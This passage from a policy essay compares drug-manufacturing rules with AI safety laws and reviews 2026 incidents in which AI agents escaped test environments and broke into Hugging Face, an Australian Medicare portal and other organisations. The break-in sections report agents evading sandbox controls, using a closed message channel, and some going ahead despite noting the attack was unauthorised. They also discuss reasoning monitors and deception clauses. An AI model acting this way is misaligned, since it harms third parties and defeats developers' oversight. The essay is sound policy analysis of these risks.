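| Validation | Partly required | Partly required | Partly required | No accepted proof that precautions work |
| Investigation of deviations | Partly required | Partly required | Partly required | Reporting duties cover only serious incidents |
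| Inspection | Partly required | Absent | Partly required | No routine visits by government inspectors |
| Recall | Partly required | Absent | Absent | No way to trace and retrieve every copy |

The state AI laws most resemble GMP in their use of written procedures. Like an AI developer, a drug company writes its own procedures, such as the one for cleaning, and breaks the law if it does not follow them. But the cleaning procedure must be good enough to prevent contamination, and an inspector can challenge one that isn't. The state laws list subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover but don't set a level of safety it must achieve. A developer could write that it will "consider" delaying a model if its staff think the risk is too high, a commitment that is hard to break. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

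After the Winthrop poisonings, the FDA also relied on companies' own descriptions of their controls, but it could keep a new drug off the market if the description was inadequate. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power over AI models.

AI safety codes also require less detailed records than GMP does. A GMP batch record links a vial to the steriliser it went through and the worker who checked it. The EU requires technical documentation of how a company trained and tested its model. The three states require developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and Illinois also requires them to keep each audit report for as long as a model is in use plus five years. None of the state laws requires records that would let an investigator trace a model's dangerous behaviour to a particular step in its training.

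No AI law creates a full equivalent of the quality unit, whose members can reject a batch that the production manager wants to ship. The state laws require each framework to describe the company's internal governance. In Illinois, auditors will also assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. A company can satisfy these rules and still let the head of sales overrule the safety team.

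California instead protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These rules help directors and the attorney general learn of problems, but they do not let the employee stop a release. New York's Act contains no whistleblower protections.

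Deviation rules differ most in what triggers them. GMP requires a company to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even a batch with too few tablets. The state laws define only four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
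- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. Under these definitions, a developer need not report the theft of its weights if nobody has been hurt. It also need not report an agent that hacks another company, unless the attack causes enough harm or involves the kind of deception in the last item. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's hack fell outside SB 53. Only the deception clause clearly covers near misses, although aviation regulators use near misses to identify dangerous procedures before a crash. The European deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if nobody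 is hurt.

Illinois comes closest to inspection in the United States. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, but a developer could comply with a framework too weak to prevent a disaster.

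*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The statute provides less clearly for the checking, since it gives the state no right to enter a company or examine a model. Officials depend on what developers send them and what whistleblowers report.

### Where the comparison holds

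The AI laws made an existing practice mandatory, as the drug law did in 1962. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them published enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on regulating AI through published frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

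A customer cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer spent six days or six months testing for dangerous capabilities. A careful developer, like a careful drug maker, can therefore lose business to a careless one unless a rule binds both.

Testing the finished product has limits for AI too. If a developer gives a model 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and sees no dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, by the calculation used earlier for laboratory experiments. At that rate, a model given 100 million similar tasks a day would fail about 30,000 times daily. Real users would also give it tasks the testers never imagined, and some would try to make it fail. These limits are a good reason to regulate how developers build and guard their models as well as how the models perform on tests.

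### Where it fails

GMP mostly codified practices whose results a company could check, such as sterilisation. Nobody yet knows which practices make an advanced AI model safe. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework, but not that a model which passed will behave well later. A model may also behave differently during a test than in use, whereas a tablet has the same contents in a laboratory as in a pharmacy. A developer could therefore follow a detailed framework and still release a dangerous model.

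Even a regulator with FDA's powers would have trouble making AI safety precautions mandatory. The courts let FDA require a manufacturing practice once someone in the industry has shown that it is feasible and valuable. An AI developer can easily show that a precaution is feasible, but showing that it is valuable would require evidence that it prevents a harm that has not happened yet.

The polio vaccine disaster suggests that a process code can help even when nobody fully understands the process. A rule requiring manufacturers to report failed lots as well as the lots they wanted to sell would have helped before anyone knew why live virus survived. The same argument supports making AI developers disclose failed tests and near misses now, before anyone can say which precautions should be compulsory. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results for models they release, but not to account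 publicly for every model they abandon.

An AI model can be easier or harder to recall than a drug, depending on how its developer releases it. If customers use the model through the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone immediately. By contrast, Winthrop still had not recovered more than a quarter of its tablets after three months. If the developer has published the weights, people can copy them without limit, and no recall can reach every copy. The Commission can order a company to withdraw such a model, but it cannot make other people delete their copies. Theft of the weights can also make a model impossible to recall. For models with published weights, nearly all the useful controls have to be in place before release.

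Models also change much faster than drugs. A company may make the same tablet for twenty years, and each batch adds evidence about whether its process works. A frontier developer trains far fewer models than a drug company makes batches, usually with new methods each time, so a good record with the last model is weaker evidence about the next. FDA took more than two years to replace its manufacturing rules in the 1970s, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

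The state laws deal with this partly by letting developers decide what goes in their frameworks, which they have to review every year. The thresholds are harder to update. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but the legislature has to make any change. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation.

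A bad batch of tablets usually harms nobody until it leaves the factory. An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research, so a safety check only at the point of sale would come too late. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. To address this risk, the state laws require regular summaries of internal use, which have no close equivalent in GMP.

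### Whether AI needs something like FDA approval

Several writers have asked whether a government agency should approve frontier models before release, as FDA approves new drugs. The FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum of experiments on a product and obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

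Carpenter and Ezell find that copying the drug approval system directly would suit AI poorly. The product is hard to define, since a model can change after release and other companies build on it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the possible harms, and some of them could spread from one system or user to others, unlike a drug's side effects. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that train a model, adapt it and sell services based on it. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, because better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could remove some of these obstacles.

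The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, is more favourable in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It emphasises that FDA's control over market entry forces companies to produce information. A drug company runs expensive trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. The institute also wants more attention to whether AI products work. American drug law has addressed whether drugs work since 1962, but none of the state AI laws addresses whether AI products do.

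Supporters of disclosure laws reply that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start for this reason. The GW Regulatory Studies Center adds that general-purpose AI is more of a service than a product, which makes product law an awkward model. Singer and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime.

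The speed argument is weaker against approval than against detailed rules, because an approval law can leave the method to the company and require only convincing evidence of safety, as the 1938 drug law did. China already has a form of approval. Since 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. The Chinese system shows that a government can require a check before release without stopping an AI industry, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could recognise a catastrophically dangerous model.

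Carpenter and Ezell's point about uncertainty is harder to answer. In 1937 a chemist could have found out that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous by giving it to animals, so Congress could reasonably demand a safety test before sale. No comparable test exists for whether an advanced AI model will escape control, and a licence based on weak tests might reassure the public more than it should. For now, an approval office could more reliably judge whether a developer had done the work its framework promised, and refuse permission if it had not. Refusal would be a much stronger penalty than a $1 million fine, but the developer would still decide most of what the framework promised.

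## What the AI incidents of 2026 have changed so far

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta admitted that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. No injuries have been reported, so these near misses are an early test of whether an incident can make a safety code binding before many people suffer. By early December the break-ins had led to a voluntary accord in the United States, plans for a regulator in Australia and several bills in Congress, but none of these had yet put a new legal duty on an AI developer. The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots had already led California to pass a binding law in 2025.

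### The break-ins and how they came to light

The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents running on several OpenAI models, chiefly one meant only for internal research, were taking a test of hacking skill. The agents got around the test environment's controls, which were supposed to keep them off the internet, and from about July 11 broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

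Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert went off on July 19, staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI admitted its role on July 21. The agents had obtained some credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found.

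In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Medicare statistics on June 18. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not seen any personal information (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). OpenAI told the government in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on September 24.

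| Developer | Organisations entered | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | The prime minister announced it 98 days later |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it about 5 days later, and OpenAI admitted its role after another 5 |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic announced it on July 30, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs |
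| Meta | One company | Meta announced it on August 5 |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it about four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in quickly because the victim noticed it and spoke up, but took months to learn of the Medicare and Google cases. Winthrop had similar control over the news of its contaminated tablets in 1941. Anthropic is a partial exception because it searched its old test runs for incidents and published what it found nine days after OpenAI's admission.

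### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made the first changes itself. After the break-in, it shut down the research model, paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in a test. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

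These are effectively manufacturing controls, and the last covers some of the work of a drug factory's quality unit. They also delayed OpenAI's largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August. In September the company paused training again and delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

But all of this is voluntary. No law requires the 30-minute rule, so OpenAI could drop it at any time, and its competitors do not have to adopt it. The company's evidence that its new monitoring would catch a different incident is also weak. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it had improved its monitors using what it learned from investigating that same incident.

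### The White House accord

On September 29, 70 days after OpenAI's admission, President Trump and six companies agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The companies promised controls on their most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with room for federal legislation later.

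The accord contains no fine, so its "morally binding" commitments are voluntary in the sense used for drug makers. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

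| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

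These dates are close, so outsiders can soon check whether the companies kept their word. The auditors would also start work a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. But a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also write the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so a company could set a very low minimum.

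*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". Careful drug makers had the same complaint about careless ones. Developers that are free to choose any auditor have a reason to choose an undemanding one, and thorough auditors then lose business.

Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. He calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open.

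### Australia's planned regulator

Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare break-in minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The order took effect at once, but it applied to the government's own computers, not to AI developers.

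The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then led a broader review. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats the break-in as an early example of the risks of advanced AI and examines whether the government is ready for others. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10, 47 days after Albanese's announcement.

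The government also announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

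The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. The one on incident reports, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report and sets no start date. If another agent enters an Australian portal before the government passes a law, the developer will have no new obligation to report it.

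Still, the proposals address what went wrong, unlike many reforms after drug disasters. Australia learned of the break-in about three months late and now plans a rule about reporting promptly.

### Bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's admission, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have made large developers publish safety frameworks that covered, among other things, their response to serious incidents and the risks of using models internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

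On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. A bill like this takes more than two days to write, so its drafters must have started before the admission, as work on the 1962 manufacturing clause began before the event that made it urgent. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that safety researchers had been predicting incidents like this for years.

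Having a draft ready did not lead to a quick vote. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members of both parties were preparing their own safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

The bills then became stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

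| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff placed inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

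The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require companies to test models before using them internally as well as before releasing them. This matters because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for public release. The Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

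The incidents probably account for only part of the change between June and December. Safety groups had attacked the plan to override state laws on the day the June draft appeared, and Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other groups in a September letter to the Senate that cited whistleblowers' accounts as well as the incidents (ARI, 2026).

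The stricter bills may also be harder to pass. Kahn found this with the ambitious bills that followed environmental disasters. Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the stricter version, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor in early December.

AI developers have drafted bills too. One that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears that passing it would forestall a stronger law. During a policy window, legislators can pass an industry's mild draft as easily as a strict one.

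### Investigations

The European Commission could act without a new law. Its enforcement powers under the AI Act began twelve days after OpenAI's admission, on a date European legislators had set long before. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and may soon open formal investigations. Because those investigations could end in a fine, the Commission's response is the only one so far with direct legal force against a developer.

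The Commission may still lose over what the Act covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not apply to the model OpenAI blames, because the company kept it for internal research. The Commission could then punish an AI developer, but not for the most serious incident of the year. The FDA had a similar problem with the poisonous elixir in 1937.

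In the United States, the scrutiny has come mainly from Congress. A September 9 document from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) calls the agents' coordination "unprecedented" and "surreal". A senator can demand explanations from a company and embarrass it in public, but cannot fine it.

The table below sorts the main responses by their legal status in early December 2026.

| Response | Status |
|---|---|
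| OpenAI's monitoring and pauses in training | Voluntary |
| White House accord and its deadlines | Voluntary |
| Australian regulator, reporting duty and new criminal offence | Proposed |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Proposed |
| Australian review of government computer systems | Binding on departments, not on developers |
| European enforcement | Binding, under a law that predates the incidents |

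### Chatbot deaths and California's SB 243

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In January 2025 State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a California bill on "companion" chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a personal relationship. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died that April. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, about two weeks before the legislature's final votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

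California's SB 243 is a small process code. A company may not offer a companion chatbot without a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The procedure must include referring them to a crisis service, and the company must publish it. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not give victims a right to sue.

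The law is also narrower than its supporters wanted. Legislators dropped a proposed ban on features that reward users unpredictably to keep them talking. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

The five conditions that recurred in the drug cases help to compare the two groups of incidents.

| Condition | Break-ins by AI agents | Chatbot deaths |
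|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Few, mostly organisations | Yes, teenagers whose parents spoke out |
| Traceable cause | Yes, from computer records | Partly, from saved conversations |
| Prepared draft | Yes, from June 2026 | Yes, from January 2025 |
| Agency with authority | Yes in the EU, very little in the US | Very little, so the law relies on private lawsuits |
| Firms that gain | Some, though they may prefer mild rules | No clear evidence |
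| Result | Promises, plans and bills | State law within a year of the Florida lawsuit |

The saved conversations served some of the same purpose as lot numbers on drugs, because parents could show reporters and legislators exactly what a chatbot had written to their child. The conversations could not prove that the chatbot caused the death, since a suicide usually has several causes, but legislators can act on less proof than a court requires.

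The clearest difference between the two columns is the visible victims. Legislators find it hard to ignore testimony from a bereaved mother, whereas few voters had heard of Hugging Face before July. But California is a poor place to test whether victims made the difference, because it enacted SB 53, which no deaths had prompted, two weeks before SB 243. A state legislature that was already willing to regulate AI can also pass a short law on one product much faster than Congress can create a national regulator. The comparison fits the idea that victims speed up legislation, but two cases in different legislatures cannot establish it.

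### Whether a harmless warning was enough

On an optimistic reading, governments moved after an incident that hurt nobody. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". An accord followed within ten weeks, and Australia promised a regulator less than seven weeks after its public learned of the Medicare case. Hashim and colleagues describe how, within a few months, vague statements that somebody should do something about AI gave way to bills that address the risks. By contrast, Congress passed the 1938 drug law only after the elixir deaths.

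Sceptics can reply that nearly everything on the list is a promise. The September letter to the Senate said the companies' transparency commitments were "ultimately only voluntary" and called for binding government standards. The accord could even delay those standards if members of Congress decide the problem is under control. FDA's new questions for drug applicants may have had this effect in 1941.

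The sceptics are right about the legal position in December 2026, but it is too early to say that the warning failed. Congress took about eight months to pass a law even after the elixir deaths, and less than five months have passed since OpenAI's admission. The new Congress that meets in January will be a better test, although the history of disaster hearings suggests that its members will become less interested with each month without another incident.

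### Getting used to near misses

More troublingly, a series of harmless incidents may make companies less careful. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers saw that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, on some flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, managers became more confident that the erosion was acceptable. In January 1986 engineers argued against launching in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

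Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance: people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the breach gradually becomes the new norm. It does not require anyone to be reckless. Barkett and colleagues list four causes:

- pressure to deliver on time, so that people who want to stop must prove there is a danger
- past success, which people mistake for evidence of safety
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from those who could act on them
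- regulators who grow too close to the companies they supervise

OpenAI's account contains a good example of the third. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages through a channel that was supposed to be closed. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, so OpenAI closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days. There were other warnings that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) points out that OpenAI had described another unreleased model's escape from its test environment a day before it admitted the breach.

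Harmless incidents offer little reassurance. The developers in the first table entered nine organisations, counting the Medicare portal, and none of the break-ins caused serious harm. By the calculation used earlier for the Moon landings, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as about 28 percent per break-in. This record is even weaker evidence about future break-ins, because the agents will be more capable.

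OpenAI's behaviour after July fits the theory less well, because a company that had come to accept break-ins as normal would not have paused its training or delayed a model. But normalization takes years, and OpenAI acted while senators and reporters were watching. A better test would be how OpenAI responds if, after ten false alarms in a month, someone proposes extending the 30-minute limit to two hours.

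Barkett and colleagues also rely on cases that ended badly: Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Many organisations presumably tolerate small departures from their rules for decades without an accident, and they are rarely studied.

Their argument also casts doubt on whether a binding process code would be enough. Boeing's aircraft went through legally required certification, but Boeing employees acting on the regulator's behalf did much of the safety work. An AI developer could likewise run every test in its framework, record the results and explain away the worrying ones. GMP's duty to investigate discrepancies partly guards against this, but only if the investigators are willing to conclude that something is wrong.

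### What "rogue" leaves out

Much of the coverage called the agents "rogue", a label Dubach objects to in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. He counts about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days, and argues for separating what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do. Ortutay reports that critics of the industry similarly blame many of the incidents on the companies' security lapses.

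Much of OpenAI's account supports these critics. The company was testing the models with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. It already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks it set the agents, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same kind of test.

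People made each of those choices. The committee that investigated the Devonport deaths looked beyond the steriliser and blamed the people who ran it. Calling an agent "rogue" blames the agent and ends the inquiry before it reaches the people who made the choices.

The critics' account is also incomplete, because no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Unlike a steriliser, some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. Better security would have stopped these agents, but a developer also needs to know why some of them went ahead, because the next model may find a gap that nobody has thought to close.

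The choice of words could affect the law. If the public thinks of a break-in as something the AI did by itself, a developer can present itself as another victim. Australia's review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence that would remove this defence. A company would commit a crime if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, whether or not anyone there intended it. Prosecutors would have to show what steps were reasonable, which would be easier if a detailed code already existed.

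## How to make AI safety rules binding before a major harm

A legislature that passes an AI safety law before a major harm has to do so without knowing which precautions work. It can impose a duty now and let a regulator set the details, or start with rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory reports and audits. Regulators of drugs, food and aircraft have tried most of these methods, though all of them can fail.

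### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and asked three experts to suggest how the state should govern AI instead. This led to a report by a larger working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may have no time left to act if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

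Bommasani and colleagues argue that harm can be predicted without a record of injuries. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They add that companies often hold the best evidence themselves. Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed the uncertainty, and the US government did not require a warning on cigarette packets until 1966. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives, but they found them secretive. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for information about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for information about the effects of their models in use.

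This is why the group favours rules that produce evidence. These rules cost companies fairly little, because companies already have much of the information, and it is useful whichever precautions turn out to work. California's SB 53 follows this approach, but Singer and colleagues write in their 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure that officials hear enough about serious incidents.

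The two reports' agreement is weaker support than it may seem because some of the same people worked on both. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the first and write the second. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

Reports do not stop a dangerous model, and if the first serious loss of control is irreversible, evidence about it will come too late. Officials may also collect reports for years without acting on them. A legislature could reduce this second risk by deciding in advance how to respond to the evidence. For example, the law could require the regulator to propose a monitoring rule within six months if audits find that two developers cannot detect an agent leaving a test environment.

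### A short law now, with details later

Congress can state a duty in a sentence or two and give an agency the power to write the detailed rules. It did this for biologics in 1902 and for drug manufacturing in 1962. FDA could issue its first packaging rule five weeks after the Tylenol poisonings because it already had this authority. New York's AI law gives a state department a similar power.

But the details may never be written, or may differ from one official to the next. The Steamboat Act of 1838 had both problems. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the Act required "suitable" lifeboats but didn't define the word, and it left local judges to appoint the inspectors. Many people who understood steamboats had money invested in building them, which disqualified them from the job. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers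 and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The boat probably had a licence, so an inspector had presumably decided that two lifeboats were enough. Congress passed a new law 33 days later that specified how many lifeboats were required.

In the more recent case of the dust explosions, the workplace safety agency had the power to write a rule but never finished one. An AI law should therefore set a deadline for the first regulations and include a basic duty that applies until they are ready. It also needs to fund staff who understand the technology, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

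### A duty to keep up with good practice

A law can also require companies to keep up with good practice as it develops, as American drug law does by requiring "current good manufacturing practice". The nearest proposal for AI comes from the Senate. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a debate over whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This power would let the secretary ask before any harm occurred, whereas a court in a negligence case could ask only after a loss.

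If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts proves effective, the secretary could ask other developers how quickly they respond and treat a much slower response as a breach. Congress would not have to pass a new law about alerts, and a developer could use a different method that worked as well.

As with drugs, such a duty cannot require a precaution that no company has yet managed, and reliably keeping a capable agent inside a test environment may be one. The duty could also make developers reluctant to try expensive precautions, because they may fear that the regulator will never let them stop. The regulator can ease that fear by letting a company drop a precaution when it has good evidence that the precaution does not work.

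### Thresholds that trigger duties

Most AI laws use a threshold to decide which companies have extra duties. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four things a law could measure, and note that some can be known only much later than others.

| What the law measures | Existing example | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | US employers with at most 10 workers are exempt from some injury records | Before training |
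| Resources used to make the model | The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Before training, as an estimate |
| Test results | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million | After training |
| Use | The EU has stricter rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

A duty to protect a model from theft during training has to depend on a figure the developer knows before training starts. A threshold based on the number of users would miss any model a company keeps for itself, including the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face break-in.

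Thresholds also go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that the cost of that much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that price, the law would no longer have covered new models trained with that much computing. A state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the dollar figure. Developers are also learning to train capable models with less computing. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3 percent of the bill's threshold for operations, yet the model beat leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

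An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause under industry pressure. A better design would use the number of training operations to trigger inexpensive duties, such as telling the regulator that the model exists, and test results to trigger expensive ones. The regulator should be able to change both the threshold and what it measures.

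A law could instead limit the risk itself. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas aviation standards do. Under those standards, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing alone could not confirm this, because by the calculation used earlier for laboratory experiments, it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single system. Aviation standards also require companies to document every stage of the software's development, so they are partly a process code.

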